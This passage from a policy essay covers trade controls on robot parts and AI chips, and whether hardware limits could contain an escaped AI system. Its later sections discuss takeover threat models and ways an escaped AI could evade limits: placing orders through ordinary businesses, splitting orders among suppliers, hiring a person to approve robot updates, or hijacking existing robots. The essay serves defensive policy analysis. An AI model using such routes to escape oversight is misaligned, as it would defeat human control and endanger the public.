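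Bethel and her co-authors think the ban came too early. American researchers depend on cheap Chinese machines, and few American alternatives exist. Unitree has cut the price of its four-legged robots from $45,000 to under $2,000 in six years. Its G1 humanoid cost about $13,500 in 2026, less than a fifth of the $74,500 that Boston Dynamics charged for its four-legged robot, Spot, at its launch in 2020. According to 24 Kanal, Sayan Mitra, a robotics professor at the University of Illinois, told CNN that replacing Chinese humanoids with American ones could cost ten times as much.

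Laboratories can still buy models the FCC has already authorised, so the damage should be small at first and grow as those models become outdated. To limit it, Bethel and her co-authors propose a special import route for registered research institutions, which could import small numbers of new foreign robots if they kept the robots off outside networks, did not resell them, recorded their locations and reported security flaws. This would address much of the concern about spying while keeping prices low for researchers, but it would not help a small factory that wants a cheap robot.

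They also object to judging a robot by where its parts come from. American robots will contain some foreign parts for at least a decade, so they want the government to fund ways of testing whether a component is safe, wherever it was made. No established method exists yet. Their other proposals include an open robot design that any American company could build on, and national test sites, since a research set-up with several robots can easily cost $1 million. For production, they want federal money to go to motors, gears and other components, because subsidising final assembly would not reduce dependence on imported parts.

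The main disagreement is over when restrictions should begin. Bethel and her co-authors want them to begin only as affordable American products become available, but those products may never appear while cheap imports remain on sale. Ukrainian component makers had this problem with cheap Chinese drone parts, but their government bought drones in huge numbers. American robot makers have no comparable customer, so a ban could leave them with a protected market that is too small to support efficient factories.

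Funding research does not guarantee a domestic industry. The US Army paid for research on four-legged robots that foreign companies then turned into products. According to a Reuters investigation that Bethel and her co-authors cite, the American version sells for about 60 times as much as the foreign one, and in much smaller numbers.

### Who would pay for tariffs on robots?

Tariffs on all imported robots would fall mainly on American allies and their customers. The Body Problem cites figures from the National Association of Manufacturers showing that Japan, Germany and South Korea supply almost 65% of American robot imports and China only 4.2%. A uniform tariff would raise about $15 on robots from those three allies for every dollar on Chinese ones. The association represents companies that buy these machines, so it has a reason to oppose tariffs, but its figures come from official trade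 data.

This argument has two limits. The figures are from mid-2025 and classify robots by the country that ships them, so they don't count Chinese parts inside German or Japanese machines. Tariffs could also differ by country. Trump ordered talks with trading partners, and he could spare those that sign agreements while charging China more.

The Body Problem, written before the October finding, also warned that the investigation might overlook the gears, screws and actuators that matter most for humanoids. The proclamation covers parts and components but lists no tariff codes, so it is too early to say which parts a tariff would affect.

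Even a high tariff on Chinese actuators might not make American ones competitive. On Morgan Stanley's figures, raising the price of a Chinese set from $22,000 to $58,000 would take a tariff of about 164%, which would make robots more expensive for the American factories that use them. The Chinese companies that supply Tesla could also avoid a tariff aimed at China by shipping from their planned factories in Thailand. The government seems aware of the cost to manufacturers, because it has reduced its steel and aluminium tariffs for certain industrial robots and components, according to The Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026). The same article notes that Trump's proclamation allows for a programme to encourage investment in American production, which would address the price gap more directly.

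### Does China weaken its position by using it?

When a country restricts supplies, its customers have a reason to find other suppliers. Mint argues that companies may keep their new suppliers even after a dispute ends, because they have already paid to find and test them. China renews the suspension of its restrictions for two months at a time, which does little to reassure these companies.

After the 2010 dispute, buyers kept getting most of their magnets from China. China's share of refining has dropped since 2023, but much of the new capacity behind that drop must have been under construction before October 2025, so the latest rules cannot have prompted it. Price floors and purchasing bans may make the change last longer this time, because they keep non-Chinese plants in business when Chinese magnets are cheap.

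China can also slow its rivals by restricting what they need to build their own industries. Its suspended October 2025 rules cover the machinery and know-how for processing rare earths, and its new robot rules cover the design of arms, hands and flexible joints. On 30 November 2026, the day China announced the robot rules, several US government agencies jointly warned that Beijing was trying to stop American companies from diversifying their supply chains.

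China probably has more to lose by withholding joints than by withholding magnets. Magnet buyers have few other suppliers, and new plants take years to build. Companies in Japan, Europe and South Korea can already make joints, but they charge more, partly because they sell so few. If China refused to sell joints, customers would have to move their orders from Chinese manufacturers to these companies, which could then invest in larger factories and lower their prices. This may be one reason why China set the limits for joints so high that most ordinary buyers will never need a licence.

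## Could limits on hardware serve as a safety measure against AI systems?

A government might restrict hardware to keep a rival state from building AI-driven machines, or to contain an AI system that has escaped its owner's control. The escaped system could still plan and communicate, but it would need people to build, power and repair the machines it used.

Staying ahead of a rival country and containing an AI system can call for opposite policies. To stay ahead, a government would stop exporting robot joints and build as many robots as it could at home. To contain an AI system, it would have to limit robots at home as much as robots abroad, because an escaped system could use either. Rules based on nationality also work better against states than against AI systems, because a Chinese or American company has a known headquarters, while an AI system could place its orders through any ordinary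 business.

Forethought argues that if robots could quickly build more robots, the leading country might gain a decisive military advantage. It also argues that many of the ways AI could overthrow humanity involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so slower industrial growth would leave more time to prevent a takeover.

### Who makes AI chips

No government is known to have tried to contain an AI system by withholding robot parts. The closest precedent is the American effort to keep advanced AI chips from China, which began in October 2022.

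A few companies dominate the production of these chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC relies on lithography machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory packaged next to the processor. Its main makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

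*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of data-centre chip design at over 90%. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the market for making the most advanced chips to other companies' designs, and Samsung had the rest. These figures are several years old, but newcomers would struggle to catch up because the lithography machines used to make these chips took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think other machines could make high-end chips, though much less efficiently.

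### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A year later it tightened the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The original limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS replaced this test with performance density, which is roughly computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to catch sales through middlemen. Any numerical limit gives manufacturers a reason to design products just below it, and China's torque limits for robot joints may have the same effect.

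In December 2024, BIS extended its export controls to more chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). It also added high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

The policy then became less consistent. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. That May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In January 2026 BIS also relaxed its policy on some chips for China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case decisions. One condition, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments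 of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to US customers.

Under these rules, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries' data centres. BIS tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

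The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre already has. A foreign operator needs permission to start renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work across several buildings.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have the legal power to restrict remote access to advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency used to say renting out computing power fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access.

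### What the chip controls achieved

The controls changed where the chips went. As the United States tightened its rules, demand fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's data centres. He also said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. Some of the new capacity was for American companies.

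Import figures show where chips arrived but not who used them, so renting and smuggling look the same in them. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* suggests that some of the chips probably went on to China, but that companies had little reason to smuggle them while renting seemed legal. If so, the new limits on renting could increase smuggling. Malaysia plans to require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, which should make missing chips easier to notice.

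China has also made more advanced chips of its own. In 2023 Huawei sold phones containing a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip, which was more advanced than many people had expected. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American rules, which suggests it saw them as serious substitutes. But neither the phone chip nor the warning shows how many AI chips China can make, and a manufacturer that produces a few good chips at great expense may still be unable to make enough for a large data centre.

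It is unclear how much of this progress the controls caused. Sastry and colleagues report concerns that the controls gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, but also the reply that China was trying to build one long before 2022. China reportedly stockpiled chipmaking equipment in anticipation of new restrictions, so the controls may have affected production only some time after they took effect.

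The number of months by which Chinese AI models trail American ones is an unreliable measure of the controls' effect, although people often use it. The lag has other possible causes, including the early investments that Google and OpenAI made in training large models. Chinese developers also kept some access to American chips, by renting them abroad or using ones they already had. Better algorithms can shrink the lag even when the controls work, because they let developers get the same results with fewer chips. The controls' effect is the difference between today's Chinese models and those that Chinese companies would have built with unlimited access to chips, which nobody can observe directly.

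The chip controls offer less help with containment. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training it. The 750 chips that BIS allows without a licence could therefore run ten or more copies. That allowance fits the rule's purpose of limiting large-scale computing by foreign companies, but an escaped AI system might need only enough chips to run one copy of itself.

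Limits on training could act earlier, before a dangerous system exists. Keep The Future Human, a campaign against uncontrolled AI, proposes tracking how much computing power AI developers use and setting hard caps through law and hardware. These caps would do little about a model that already exists, especially if somebody has published or stolen it.

### What makes hardware governable

Sastry and colleagues give four properties that make computing power easier to govern than other things AI developers need:

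- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips uses more than 25 megawatts, and its data centre needs large buildings, cooling equipment and a power connection. Some data centres could still be underground or inside other industrial sites.
- It is excludable, meaning that the owner can stop others from using it. A data centre can disconnect a customer, or a hacker once it notices the intrusion. Nobody can take back an algorithm that people have already downloaded.
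- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and measure their speed and memory.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, so a government can control many buyers by regulating a few companies.

The table applies the same properties to robot hardware. Sastry and colleagues rated only the chips. The other ratings are new judgements based on the market and technical figures already discussed, and they apply to purchases for a small workshop.

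| Hardware | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | High | High | High | High |
| Magnets | Low: enough for 100 humanoids fit on a pallet | Medium: middlemen can resell them | Medium: easy to weigh, but all rare-earth types share a customs code | High: China makes 94% of the main type |
| Reducers | Low: small, and common in ordinary machines | Medium: middlemen can resell them | Medium: easy to count, but precision varies | Medium: few large makers, in more than one country |
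| Integrated joints | Low: ten can fit in a suitcase | Medium: middlemen can resell them | High: anyone can test torque and weight | Medium: several countries can make them |
| Whole robots | Medium: large, but usually indoors | Medium: sellers can refuse, but hackers may take control | Medium: easy to count, but new software changes what they can do | Low for industrial arms, high for humanoids |

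No robot hardware scores high on all four properties. Magnets come closest to chips in concentration, but they are much harder to trace. To stop the pump workshop, a government would have to find a few kilograms of magnets or one robot arm plugged into an ordinary socket.

Larger projects are easier to detect. A supplier would notice an order for enough magnets to build a million humanoids. A robot industry would also need factories, power lines and freight, which satellites and tax inspectors can detect.

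A government could copy the chip rule and require a licence only for buyers of more than, say, 10,000 joints a year. That would exempt most workshops and laboratories, but 10,000 joints are enough for about 350 humanoids with 28 joints each, or more than 1,600 six-jointed arms. An AI system could also split its orders among several companies. The government would then need to know who controlled each buyer, much as BIS now asks chip suppliers to find out who owns a data centre's customers.

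Robots are also harder to take back than computing power, because many AI developers rent their chips, while factories usually own their robot arms. A manufacturer could rent out robots that stop working unless it reauthorises them every week. But the connection that lets the manufacturer switch off a robot might also let a hacker control it.

### Registering robots

China has gone furthest in tracking individual robots. In May 2026 it launched a national register that gives each humanoid a 29-character code for its country, manufacturer, model and serial number. More than 100 companies have issued codes to over 28,000 robots, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Epoch AI estimates that factories built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so the register probably covers a large part of the industry.

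CGTN says a robot without a code cannot enter the Chinese market. The Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes parts of the system, including the robots' "ID cards", as still to come, so enforcement may be less complete than CGTN suggests.

Jiang reports in *China to give every humanoid robot a digital ID* that officials want to trace products to monitor risks. CGTN adds that manufacturers must recall robots with common defects and that the register should clarify who is responsible for them. These measures are meant for ordinary product safety, not for containing an escaped AI system.

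Still, the register could help with containment. It records each robot's software history, work environments and current joint wear, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*. If a robot that should be in storage showed fresh joint wear, an inspector could ask why. China also bans companies from refurbishing and reselling scrapped humanoids, which removes one source of second-hand machines. But the register covers only humanoids. The pump workshop could use an industrial arm, and nobody would have to register its joints separately.

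A draft motion in the European Parliament proposed a register of advanced autonomous robots much earlier, in 2016, with a fund linked to each robot to cover its legal liabilities. VDMA, which represents German robot makers, said the proposals were too complicated and too early, according to Fortune (2016). The Next Web reports that neither Europe nor the United States has a system like China's.

### Limiting what robots can do

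The most detailed proposals for limiting robots come from the American research organisation RAND. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry that an attacker could use highly capable AI to take over millions of robots that people already own. The attacker could be a criminal, a foreign state or an AI system that nobody controls. In the paper's worst cases, hijacked robots and vehicles attack fuel tanks and block the roads that emergency services need.

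They are most concerned about robots that can move around, handle objects skilfully and run a powerful AI model on their own computers. They suggest several possible rules:

- Keep AGI out of robots' control systems and use narrower AI for navigation and specific tasks.
- Stop AGI from building or downloading robot controllers unless a person authorises and supervises it.
- Let robots receive software updates only when they are connected by wire to an authorised charging station.
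- Block wireless signals except those from authorised controllers, and give robots a safe way to shut down by radio.
- Limit speed, reach and torque where a robot's job allows it.

Vermeer and colleagues also suggest banning fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the benefits cannot justify the extreme risks. Such a ban would restrict some autonomous factories, but not one in which robots build more robots from harmless materials.

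The general principle is to give a robot only the abilities its job requires. A hacker can do much less with a robot vacuum cleaner than with a humanoid robot. A robot with a small computer can't run a large AI model by itself, but an AI system elsewhere could control it if the robot accepted outside instructions. Limits on wireless signals and updates therefore matter as much as limits on computers.

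Torque limits would do less to stop the pump workshop, because an arm too weak to seriously hurt a person may still be strong enough to tighten small screws. The rules also affect an owner differently from a hacker. If an AI system hired somebody to run the workshop, that person could plug in the arm at an authorised station and approve its next update.

*ARC* (2026) proposes independent certification for robots and separate permission for each place where they work. It argues that being able to do a task does not mean a robot should be allowed to do it. A hospital, for example, would need approval to use a robot on its site even if the robot had passed general safety tests. This could stop a legitimate owner from using a robot carelessly, but someone would still have to notice if an AI system used one without permission.

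The physicist Max Tegmark shares RAND's concern but doesn't propose limits on parts. He told Canadian parliamentarians that robots much smarter than people could build factories and make more robots, according to openparliament.ca. He wanted governments to treat AI companies like other companies, which would put the main controls on the AI system rather than its machines.

Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that their own rules would be hard to enforce. Governments and companies would first have to agree that a ban was worth its drawbacks. Inspectors would have to check huge numbers of robots, and manufacturers could meet the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. The researchers find that nearly all, if not all, broad restrictions on combinations of abilities would also make American companies less competitive.

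### Ordinary industry and existing machines

Most buyers of magnets, reducers and joints, such as carmakers, have nothing to do with dangerous AI. A strict limit would harm these businesses unless officials could distinguish their orders from those of an escaped AI system. Advances in factory robots also help the military, as ITIF's *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* (2026) points out, so governments have a further reason to keep developing these robots.

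Hardware limits could seriously hinder a country that wants more automation. Only 8.3% of American manufacturing firms use robots, according to ITIF, a technology policy group, which calculates that the United States has 70% of the robots that would be expected from its wages. A limit on all robots would make it harder to close this gap, whereas RAND's limits on particular abilities would still let a factory buy specialised machines.

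A limit on new parts also leaves in place the 5 million industrial robots already in factories. Old robots may remain useful for longer than old chips. Forethought estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a company with five-year-old chips gets less than a fifth of the computing power per dollar that a buyer of new ones gets. This is a serious handicap in competing to train the best model. But a five-year-old robot arm that still works can assemble the same pump as well as it did when new.

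Better software could make existing hardware more dangerous. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives roughly even odds that AI systems could make AI progress accelerate through software improvements alone. If so, an AI system could become much better at planning, hacking and controlling robots without any new chips. Limits on robot production would still slow the growth of a robot industry, but they would not stop existing robots from becoming more capable.

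### Could controls move production to less careful countries?

If one country restricts robots, manufacturers can move to another. Forethought argues that an AI boom that depended on building chip factories, mines and power stations would favour countries with strong industry and permissive rules, such as China and Saudi Arabia. It also thinks authoritarian governments may generally be better at expanding industry quickly.

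This is a particular problem for American limits, because Chinese companies already make almost all humanoids. Vermeer and colleagues fear that dependence on Chinese robots would give China opportunities for spying and sabotage in the United States. Limits that made American robots more expensive, but not imported ones, could increase that dependence. The United States could also restrict imports, as it has begun to do, but manufacturers abroad could still build robots for other countries.

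Building more robots in the United States would reduce dependence on China, but it would also give an escaped AI system more machines to take over. Vermeer and colleagues therefore want the country to protect its robotics industry and make its robots harder to hijack. Secure updates and reliable off switches would serve both aims better than a general shortage of robot joints, because they protect the robots factories need without preventing their use.

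Production in China would not necessarily be less careful. China has a national register of humanoids and the United States does not, though a register doesn't prove that the robots are secure. The two governments could recognise each other's identification codes for robots and share information about missing ones. A Chinese standards official told CGTN that China's code system could support international recognition, but the reason he gave was to help Chinese companies sell more humanoids abroad.
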